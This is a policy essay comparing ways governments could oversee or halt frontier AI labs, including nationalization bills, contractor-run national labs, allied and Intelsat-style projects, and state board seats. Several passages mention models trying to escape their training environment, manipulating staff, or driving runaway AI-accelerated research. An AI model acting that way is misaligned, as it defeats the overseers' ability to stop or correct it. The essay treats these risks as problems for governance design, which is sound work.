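Nationalization has appeared in Congress as an option for officials to study. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) announced a wide-ranging draft bill in March in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Cairo Review reports that the draft refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The office's summary, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes a testing programme at the Department of Energy but doesn't mention nationalization.

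U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had used the same six words before Blackburn's draft, in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a similar programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", and nationalization is the only option the clause names.

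Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this perhaps the bill's most controversial clause and reports that Hawley and Blumenthal defend the planning for extreme scenarios as a strength. The Cairo Review similarly interprets Blackburn's wording as early contingency planning.

The 2025 bill would give officials much more evidence than power to act on it. It bars developers who don't cooperate from deploying a model, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. A lab that refused to take part could therefore keep using an untested model for its own research, though it would face the daily fine. If the tests revealed a feedback loop, the department could report it to Congress and recommend a remedy, but the bill gives it no power to halt a lab that had cooperated.

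### What a well-designed project would contain

Owning a lab would help little if bad news took months to reach anyone who could act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes in detail how the US government could centralize AGI development more safely, without taking a side on whether it should.

Under one proposal, an engineer who noticed a model trying to break out of its training environment could have the run stopped at once, however junior they were, by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt to the project's audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide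 whether to restart. The president could also order a halt. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord.

Her model for urgent messages is CRITIC, a system the US set up in 1959 to warn the president of threats to national security. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Even if research were ten times faster, a day's delay would allow only ten days of progress at the old pace.

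Restarting a run would take much more than stopping one. The technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that going ahead is acceptably safe), and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The team would face the same test before training began, after its main stage, before any internal deployment, and whenever it wanted to give a model access to new systems or more computing power. The board would also receive reports at set intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list.

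To guard against recursive self-improvement, the board would limit the authority of AI systems in research and require closer oversight as the research sped up. Its members would be civilian technical experts, perhaps nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress would give the board legal authority over the project. It would have more power than the board that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, whose recommendations the Department of Energy can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the proposed board to technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others, to keep it from gaining too much power.

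Her plan would also let staff send objections anonymously, through a representative, to an independent panel. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, separately from the managers who decide how much risk to accept. A geopolitics division would follow other countries' progress, and a national laboratory would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to slow down.

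A law could impose much of this on private labs, but it would not remove the pressure of domestic competition. Private labs have rules about when to pause, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A single national project would have no domestic rivals and could apply one set of thresholds without that pressure. She accepts that fear of a foreign rival could still tempt the people running it to take risks when test results were inconclusive.

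A project that followed these rules strictly might also stop often. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that had bought the labs to win a race would find those pauses very hard to accept.

### Protecting models from theft

A halt is less effective if someone has already stolen the model, because the thief can continue the work. Supporters of a single project say it would be easier to protect. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the case that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and access to the government's best protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding from RAND, a policy research institute, that it may be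 impossible to keep determined states from stealing model weights without government help.

Suppose, for illustration, that three private labs each have an independent 20% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project replacing all three would make a theft less likely as long as its own risk stayed below 49%, nearly two and a half times the risk at each private lab.

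Forethought gives reasons why the risk could rise that far. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it sooner and harder. It might also employ more people and fill more buildings than the separate labs put together, which would give spies more ways in. And if pooled computing power put the project further ahead, each theft would do more damage. The government could instead provide strong security to several private labs or require it of them. Forethought concludes that the effect on theft is unclear. It tentatively believes centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because of how much power the project would hold.

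Opponents also point to the government's security record. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counts 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Department of Energy between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear components in US nuclear weapons. The Foundation admits that AI companies' security sometimes falls short too. Break-ins on business networks are weak evidence of how well the department would guard the kind of data centre Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind, which would have no outside connection. But they are a reason not to assume that public ownership would by itself improve security.

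### The price of a takeover

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which courts usually interpret as the fair market price. When OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations, according to Schneier and Sanders. At a trillion dollars each, the two would cost ten times the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress manages. The buyer would also take on their debts and their contracts for computing power. Google DeepMind would be harder to price because it is part of Alphabet and has no shares of its own.

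Schneier and Sanders avoid most of this cost by waiting for the companies to fail. Their plan suits someone who wants to rescue a useful public service, but its timing is wrong for someone who fears a feedback loop. Investors would probably pay more for a lab whose research was speeding up, so the lab would cost the most when the case for stopping it was strongest. A crash might lower the price, but at a time when there was nothing urgent to stop.

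Supporters can reply that the state would be buying a business with revenue and could repay the money it borrowed from the profits. That works only if the lab keeps growing. A government that planned to hold the lab back would be paying investors a price based on growth it intended to prevent.

Congress could make the labs cheaper to buy by first passing strict limits on training. But limits that went too far might themselves require compensation, and a Congress that had passed strict limits would already have much of the power to stop AI development that it wanted from buying the labs. Jennings's approach of taking only the most advanced models would also cost less, but the government would still have to attract the people who know how to work with them.

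The Cairo Review predicts that a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and competition law that would be hard to settle quickly. These questions may delay a takeover less than they seem to, because a government with the legal authority can often take property first and settle the price later. Emergency law might supply that authority, but the government would still owe compensation.

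### Staff who can leave

A government can buy a lab's computers and model weights, but the lab's researchers can resign. A former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, writing as jhallard, thinks resignations would defeat a forced takeover. jhallard made this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a response to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Labs have no fixed recipe for a good model, and much of what they know exists only in the judgement and habits of particular people. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each but still hadn't caught up when jhallard wrote.

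California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so researchers can move freely. Many of the most important ones are already rich and care more about the work than the salary. They might not leave straight away. In jhallard's imagined takeover, people first stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and a government-ordered job takes twice as long as usual. Then a few senior people resign. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the state has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

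Schneier and Sanders's plan would make staff more likely to leave, since they want to bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. They hope that a return to the labs' original public mission would persuade people to stay. Aschenbrenner's project might attract people who want to serve their country, but it would put off those who object to military work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has some sympathy for the general idea of a government project. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes him as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project".

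The departures would badly hurt a project trying to win an AI race. A government that wanted to slow AI down could accept a slower lab, as long as the people who left didn't build frontier models somewhere else. But jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, whose job is to make models behave as intended, to leave first. They are among the people most likely to recognize a dangerous result, so the new owner could lose some of the knowledge that the merger was supposed to secure.

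The Chinese government has far more power over its companies, but it too worries that a state-owned lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind. According to The Cairo Review, it therefore prefers to steer its leading labs through data rules, access to computing and official guidance.

Automation may weaken the staff's position. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, jhallard argues, while one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would be much easier for a government to control. A government could wait for that, but by then AI would be doing most of the research, and the feedback loop that supporters of a merger want to be able to stop might already be under way. If the government acts earlier, it risks leaving the lab unable to function.

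### Labs beyond the owner's reach

A government that owned every frontier lab in its country still could not stop labs abroad. In early 2026, jhallard estimated that American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American project stopped completely and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the Chinese labs would catch up in about seven months, or about three and a half if AI doubled the speed of their research.

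Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Schneier and Sanders say these free competitors are only a few months behind the leading labs. A government owner could keep its next model secret, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A takeover might also make open models more popular. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's control over releases makes them, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear sudden interference. Researchers and investors could leave too, and Lockwood asks in *The National Security Case for Public AI* what would stop AI work from moving to countries with lighter rules.

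Supporters reply that pooling the country's computing power might lengthen its lead and so allow a longer pause, though Forethought warns that China might respond by centralizing its own labs. They also argue that a government that owned its labs could offer to stop all of them at once as part of an international agreement, whereas Anthropic can speak only for itself. Jennings opposed a pause by one country but thought an agreement between the United States and China could be a major step towards safer AI. The other country would still want proof that work had stopped, and it might trust inspectors more than the word of the government that owned the labs.

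## The case for a joint public-private project

A government takeover of a lab would be expensive and might drive away the staff who make the lab worth owning. Supporters of a joint project, in which government and companies fund and govern AI development together, hope to avoid both problems. A company would still hire, pay and manage the researchers. The state would contribute money, land, electricity or security, and its officials would have a place inside the project, where they could see results without waiting for the company to report them.

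Some commenters on Forethought's 2024 essay about a single Western project thought such a project would also be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree to a pause than if several labs were competing. One commenter expected most technical talent to stay with the teams that build models rather than join a body that oversees them. If so, a government that only regulates labs may never know as much as one that is a partner in the project. Another commenter doubted that a project without competitors would be well managed, because research depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and priorities, and the best of several rivals would probably make better ones.

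### A public site with a private operator

The United States already runs most of its national laboratories as a kind of public-private partnership. According to the Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024), the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material after the Second World War without losing the scientific and industrial expertise behind the atomic bomb, so it chose to own the sites and have contractors operate them. Under this arrangement, according to the department's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) names these laboratories as natural starting points for government partnerships on secure AI development.

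The contractor employs the staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An AI laboratory run this way could therefore compete for researchers who wouldn't accept a civil service salary.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025) sets the general terms for contractor-run research centres. The centre must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency, which must have enough in-house expertise to judge the work. An industrial firm can operate the centre if the centre is autonomous or a clearly separate unit of the firm. In principle, OpenAI or Google could run such a centre and keep its commercial business.

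But the duty to disclose covers the centre's affairs, not those of its parent company. If the parent kept its best models on its own servers, officials would get first-hand evidence about the centre's work but not about those models. The centre is also barred from using its privileged access to information or facilities to compete with private firms, which would make it hard for the centre to sell its models to the public. The arrangement lets officials see acceleration only if the most advanced research moves to the government's site.

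Either side could stop work there. The operator's managers control the computers day to day, and the department could intervene under its safety and security powers. A contract for an AI laboratory would still have to name the official who can order a stop and specify the evidence that justifies it, because the general rules set no condition for stopping research that is speeding itself up.

The operator of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is paid very differently from a private lab. It is Triad National Security, a partnership of the Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists its contract as "cost plus fixed fee" and "cost plus award fee". Under such a contract, the government repays the operator's costs and adds a fee. It sets part of the fee in advance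 and bases the rest on how well it thinks the operator has done.

Suppose an AI laboratory's operator earns a fixed fee of $50 million a year and can earn another $100 million for performance. A three-month halt would not reduce the fixed fee, and the government would keep paying wages. But if half of the performance fee depended on finishing a model on time, the halt would put $50 million at risk. The department would set the criteria, so it could instead tie that half to how promptly the operator reported signs of acceleration, and the operator would then gain from reporting bad news.

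The operator also wants to keep the contract. Under the regulation, the sponsoring agreement can last no more than five years before a review and renewal. The Department of Energy's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* reports that the operator of Argonne National Laboratory won a five-year base term in 2006 with 15 possible extensions, and has earned all 15. Control over renewal gives the sponsor a lot of influence. That will encourage candour if the sponsor wants it, but an operator whose sponsor wants fast results may learn not to voice its doubts.

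### An alliance with one training cluster

The national laboratory model leaves one government in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. The allies might include the UK, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies would include AI labs, cloud providers and the firms that design and make advanced chips. Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies joined in three tiers, partly according to what they paid. He admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

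The partners would build one computing cluster in the United States, and US security agencies would guard it. Belfield considered spreading the work over several countries but found that this would cost more, make secrets harder to protect and make it harder to prove that nobody was training a model covertly. In one experiment he cites, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

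After a pilot, the partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and train the next model. Other labs would join later. Belfield would not ban them from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Companies could still profit from the results, and licensed firms or public agencies in each country could adapt the finished models for local use.

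Belfield compared this allied partnership with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He ranked it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding hostile rivalry, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. He ranked private projects last on legitimacy, security and safety. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says the field has reached no consensus.

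He objects to private projects on grounds of legitimacy because a company would make decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. Several elected governments together would have a better claim to make those decisions, though most of the world's people can't vote in any of those countries.

Belfield measures security on RAND's five-level scale. A lab at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the top two levels protect against determined states. In 2024 he wrote that no company had reached the third level, and he doubted that companies would go to the top two by themselves because of the effect on working life. Staff might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, submit to checks on their finances and relationships, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield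 expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research severely. A joint project could therefore match a private lab's salaries and still lose the people jhallard expects to resign after a takeover.

Belfield discusses several ways for members to vote but thinks the United States would fear deadlock or being outvoted. He thinks it would more likely make decisions itself after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The partners would at least have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. That information would help them judge a planned run, but it would not show how much of the research AI was doing between runs unless they agreed to share those figures too.

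An ally's threat to leave the project is serious because allies control parts of the chip supply chain that the US cannot yet replace. The threat would work slowly, however, because cutting off chips or chipmaking equipment could delay the next cluster but would not stop the existing one.

### The satellite consortium as a model

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed Intelsat to own a global satellite network. Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, managed the network and hired other firms to build the satellites. By 1969 the network covered every continent.

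Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the network. The US had 60.1% of the vote at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American vote, so the US had to persuade at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

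The philosopher William MacAskill adapts these rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later on less favorable terms. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks greater control over its development, including the ability to stop and start, would justify that.

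The draft treaty addresses feedback loops outside the project. Members would agree not to train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved the training and could check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that had kept to the training limit and not attacked members. Members that joined later could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's outline, the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders.

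The treaty's list of major decisions includes which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to put on the values it learns. Halting a training run isn't on the list, so the US could decide by itself whether to stop one.

The treaty text also leaves out the requirement for six founders to agree. Without it, the US could make major decisions alone if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted. The US would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just enough.

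Allies would have two other ways to influence a halt. The treaty requires AI development to follow a responsible scaling policy (rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs), which members must approve by a two-thirds majority. They could use this policy to define in advance what speed of research requires a pause. The outline also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the US tried to seize the project, but the treaty text omits these too.

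In a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the US might refuse kill switches. A milder alternative would be for each founding country to own a fixed share of the chips and have the means to destroy them. A country that destroyed its share would reduce the project's computing power but leave everyone else's chips running, and this would be a poor way to seek a short delay, such as two weeks for extra tests.

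MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he wrote the proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make companies solve alignment. He also worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as part of a line of research the group does not plan to pursue further. MacAskill still tentatively favours an international project, and thinks a good version is worth preparing in case a sudden political change creates demand for one.

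### One trainer and many sellers

A comment under Forethought's 2024 essay suggests that a central project should only pre-train models, which is the first and largest stage of training, and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five competing companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could not sell anything, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying.

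Only the joint project would be allowed to increase the computing power used for pre-training, which would end the domestic race to train the largest model. It would have no sales, so it would lose no revenue by pausing. However, companies that depended on its next model would lose revenue during a pause and would probably press it to restart.

The plan's weak point, for anyone worried about a feedback loop, is an exception that would let the central body do whatever further training it needed to turn its models into AI research agents. The companies would see better models arriving sooner, but the body whose research was speeding up would keep the experiment logs. The comment says somebody would have to monitor the body closely but doesn't say who. It also acknowledges that more work is needed to show whether anyone could reliably limit the body's power.

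### If research speed doubled in a month

Suppose the staff of a joint project find that their research is going twice as fast as a month ago. AI agents are running most of the experiments, and nobody is sure whether the pace will level off.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who can halt the work | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | The operator's staff, then the sponsoring department | The operator's managers or the department | The department, and above it the president |
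| Allied partnership | Company staff and US officials, then allies if the US informs them | The companies at the cluster or the US government | The US government |
| Intelsat for AGI | The hired company, then the member countries | The company, or the US with its majority | The US, unless founders have kill switches |
| Shared training body | Its own staff and whoever monitors it | Its managers | A governing body that the proposal leaves undefined |

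In all four designs, researchers would be the first to notice AI research speeding up, and in the first three they probably work for a contractor. Most of these plans don't include rules on whether those researchers can act themselves. Even the emergency stop that Hastings-Woodhouse would give junior staff might not cover a doubling of research speed, because no model has misbehaved and nobody is in immediate danger. The project would need a specific threshold for research speed.

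An employee who took the matter outside the project might not be legally protected. US law protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger could be very hard to prove for AI. She suggests Congress could protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

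At a national laboratory, an operator that saw AI accelerating would have to tell the department, and the department could order a halt. If the operator stopped first and the department disagreed, the department could tell it to resume. The operator could refuse, but it might then lose the contract at the next renewal.

In the allied partnership, the US government could halt the work the same day. If it preferred to continue, allies could protest, withdraw their money or cut off future chips, but none of these would stop the experiments already running.

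The Intelsat plan gives the same result if the question is only whether to halt a run. The result is less clear if the project has just finished a new model and wants its researchers to use it, which might double their speed again. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, and a definition in the treaty would settle whether "deploy" covers internal use. If it does, the US would need its allies' agreement before the model could start work on its own successor, as long as the six-founder rule was in force. If it covers only release to customers, the allies would have no say over internal use, which is the decision that matters most here.

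Another paper in the series proposes instead that the US pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses a defined threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties on how to manage an intelligence explosion. The pause would start before the negotiations, so delays in reaching agreement would do less harm. Forethought is unsure whether the technical details and enforcement would work.

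### Shared responsibility, shared profits

When several partners have the power to act, each may wait for another to do it. The operator of a national laboratory could say it had sent the department every report, and the department could say the operator was running the experiments. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre where the immigration service left its powers unused in much the same way. An AI project could reduce this risk by requiring one named official to answer each warning within a set number of hours, and by pausing work if no answer came. That official would need staff who could understand the logs. Otherwise the department would own the site and receive full disclosure, but the operator would keep what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

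Profit is a harder problem, particularly in the Intelsat plan. Each voting member would own shares and receive part of the profits, with votes in proportion to shares, so the country with the most votes would also lose the most money from a halt. Countries outside the project would receive profits too, as a reward for not training their own frontier models. This gives them a good reason to stay out of the race, but few governments would then gain financially from a pause. In Belfield's partnership, the companies' willingness to take part depends on whether they expect to profit.

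One advantage of the national laboratory model is that the contractor gets its costs back plus a fixed fee, so it has less to lose from a halt. MacAskill's project could get some of the same benefit by giving each founder one vote on halts, regardless of how much it invested. But the US would have to give up its majority on those votes, which he designed to win American support.

Slow votes do the most harm when work continues in the meantime. If research speed stayed at double its old level, a 60-day delay like Intelsat's would allow about as much research as four months at the old pace. If the speed kept doubling every month from there, the delay would allow nearly nine months' worth. Intelsat's members were voting on whether to approve contracts and launches, so launches waited while they argued. A training run is already under way when the warning arrives, so it continues during a deadlock.

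The project could reverse that default by making work easy to stop and hard to restart, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for a purely national project. But an easy stop makes mistaken halts more likely. Suppose each of nine founders had a 2% chance in any month of calling for a halt by mistake, independently of the others. If any one of them could stop the work, there would be a mistaken halt about one month in six. If two had to call for it in the same month, that would fall to about one month in 76. Washington might also accept a short pause that needed two members more readily than a kill switch that any one could use.

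## The case for public shares and state seats on company boards

Rather than buy a lab or build a new one, a government can take some of a lab's shares, appoint some of its directors, or both, and leave private managers to run the business. This is co-governance, in which the state has a binding say in a company's decisions while private owners remain. Researchers would keep their employer, so fewer of them might resign than jhallard expects after a takeover. What the state gains depends on the rights that come with its shares, and some arrangements would bring it only money.

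### What a director can see and do

A regulator can usually demand only what the law allows, and needs a rule to enforce before it can act. A director sees major plans before the company carries them out and can question executives about things that break no rule. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. The board as a whole approves budgets and can dismiss the chief executive. A director who suspected a feedback loop could ask for the experiment logs immediately, while a regulator might first have to work out which law covered them.

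Directors may see and control much less than their formal powers suggest. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days because most of the staff had threatened to leave. Government-appointed directors would depend on executives and staff in the same way.

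Shareholders have weaker rights than directors. They elect directors, vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, and receive any dividends, but they have no general right to see research results. A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers but can't vote. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. An observer's obligations come mostly from a contract, so a government could settle in advance what its observer may tell officials.

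A golden share lets a government veto listed decisions regardless of how much of the company it owns. But officials can't veto a decision they haven't heard about, and a golden share gives them no right to information unless its terms include one. A large shareholding could be less useful than a board observer for finding evidence that AI is accelerating, and less useful than a well-drafted golden share for stopping it.

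### Half the stock of the largest AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would put a one-time 50% tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, which they would pay in stock to be held by a public fund. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, quotes him as saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

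Companies would have to pay with new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Whenever the company later issued shares, for example to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra stock to raise the state's holding to at least 60%.

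Unlike a purchase at market prices, this bill would pay shareholders nothing. They might challenge it under the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

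The tax would reach well beyond frontier labs, to data centres, AI chips and advanced robots. But an independent lab that was funded by investors, kept its models for its own research and sold almost nothing would stay under the $200 million sales threshold. Stix and colleagues expected some of the most capable systems to remain inside companies. A threshold based on computing power alone would catch such a lab. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations to define which models count, but a company must also meet the sales threshold.

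Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Google, for instance, could not keep its AI business and its search advertising under one owner. This would prevent the public from acquiring half of a search engine along with half of an AI business, but it would also force a lab to reorganise quickly while continuing its research.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval. Much would therefore depend on who controlled those appointments. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so the commissioners would have to choose between them when they conflict, as they might if a halt served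 public safety but harmed solvency.

Sanders's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one seat as for "AI safety expertise". The bill calls for experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so someone who had spent a career making models more capable would qualify.

Nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could become a commissioner. This rule would keep out people with recent ties to the labs, but also most people with first-hand knowledge of current frontier research. The commission could hire experts, but a government pay scale would cap their salaries at less than $200,000 a year, while leading researchers can earn tens of millions. The commission might have formal authority but little real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

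### How many seats half the shares would win

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed published before the bill, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill does not guarantee this. It requires the commission to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow, which depends on each company's voting rules.

Under cumulative voting, shareholders can give all their votes to a few candidates. A shareholder with half the shares can guarantee themselves five seats on a board of ten, but only four on a board of nine. Few large American companies use this system. In most contested elections, shareholders cast their votes separately for each seat, and the candidates with the most votes win.

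Suppose a company has 200 shares and the fund owns 100 of them. If every private shareholder backed the same rival candidates, the vote for each seat would tie at 100 to 100. But some shareholders rarely vote. If private shareholders cast only 80 votes, the fund's candidates would win every seat by 100 to 80. The bill could therefore let the state choose the whole board rather than half of it.

The bill could also give the state no new seats. Anthropic created a special class of shares for a trust that can elect a majority of its board, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its for-profit company. The bill would give the fund half of every class of shares, including special ones. If a single trust held the other half of a class, it would always vote, so any disagreement with the fund would end in a tie. The bill has no tie-breaking rule. Under Delaware law, directors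 normally stay until shareholders elect someone else, so a tie would usually leave the current directors in place.

### Blocking a decision and stopping a training run

With half the votes, the fund could block a resolution but would need one more vote to guarantee passing it. It could stop a merger, which normally requires a majority of all shares. If a resolution needs only a majority of the shares taking part, low turnout could let the fund pass it. For example, if 180 of 200 votes took part, the fund's 100 votes would be about 56%.

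None of this gives the fund direct control over research. Delaware law leaves the management of a company to its board. A shareholder resolution to halt a training run would therefore usually be only advisory, and the fund would have to act through its directors.

Suppose a board has five state directors who oppose a run and five private directors who support it. A tied vote prevents the run if the company needs the board's approval to start it. Once the run has started with an approved budget, however, the board must vote to stop it, and a tie lets it continue. The state directors can still block new spending, but the lab may already have enough computers to keep its AI agents working for months.

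Many decisions that could speed up research would never reach the board. Executives or research managers decide which model the staff use, how many experiments its agents may run and how much computing power each team gets. A company could change this by requiring a board vote before each new internal deployment and at set points during training, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national project. Five state directors could then stop the work by withholding their votes. Without such a rule, even six state directors might not hear about a dangerous experiment until it had finished.

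Replacing directors would take time, because Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and the lab's research would continue in the meantime. Removing a director before the end of a term also normally takes a majority of all shares, so a fund with exactly half would be one vote short. With that stake, the government could not reliably dismiss a lab's chief executive on suspicion, which Hart and colleagues say it can do with a general.

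An owner with half of every leading lab might still be able to slow them all down together, which no single lab can do. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone would matter less if the same shareholder voted for a pause at OpenAI and Google's AI business on the same day. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. Anyone who wanted to keep a lab running could argue in court that a joint pause broke this rule.

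The American Action Forum objects that state directors with identical goals would vote alike in every boardroom, whatever the bill forbids. It compares them to people who sit on the boards of two competitors, an arrangement US antitrust law generally prohibits. This concern is reasonable for decisions about prices or products. But a safety pause is one of the few cases in which coordination is the purpose, so the bill would need an explicit, time-limited exception for it.

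### A public that earns more when AI speeds up

Sanders's office values the fund at about $7 trillion. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, or about $350 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million people, that is about $1,030 each.

The payment would rise and fall with the companies' share prices. If a long halt to frontier research cut those prices by 30%, the annual total would fall to $245 billion and each person would get about $720. A family of four would lose about $1,200 a year. If acceleration continued and share prices doubled, it would gain more than $4,000. Voters who received these payments would have a reason to oppose a halt, and so would members of Congress who had promised to spend the money on health care or housing.

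A short pause would cost them much less, because the bill averages the fund's month-end values. If prices fell by 30% for three months and then recovered, the year's payment would drop by about $77 a person. Averaging over several years, as Alaska does when it withdraws money from its oil fund, would make the loss in any one year even smaller. The conflict of interest is therefore weaker for a pause to run extra tests than for a halt with no end date.

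The bill protects the commissioners from some of this pressure. They could not own stock in covered companies, and the president could remove them during their five-year terms only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the public they were supposed to represent would also be asking them to keep the labs running.

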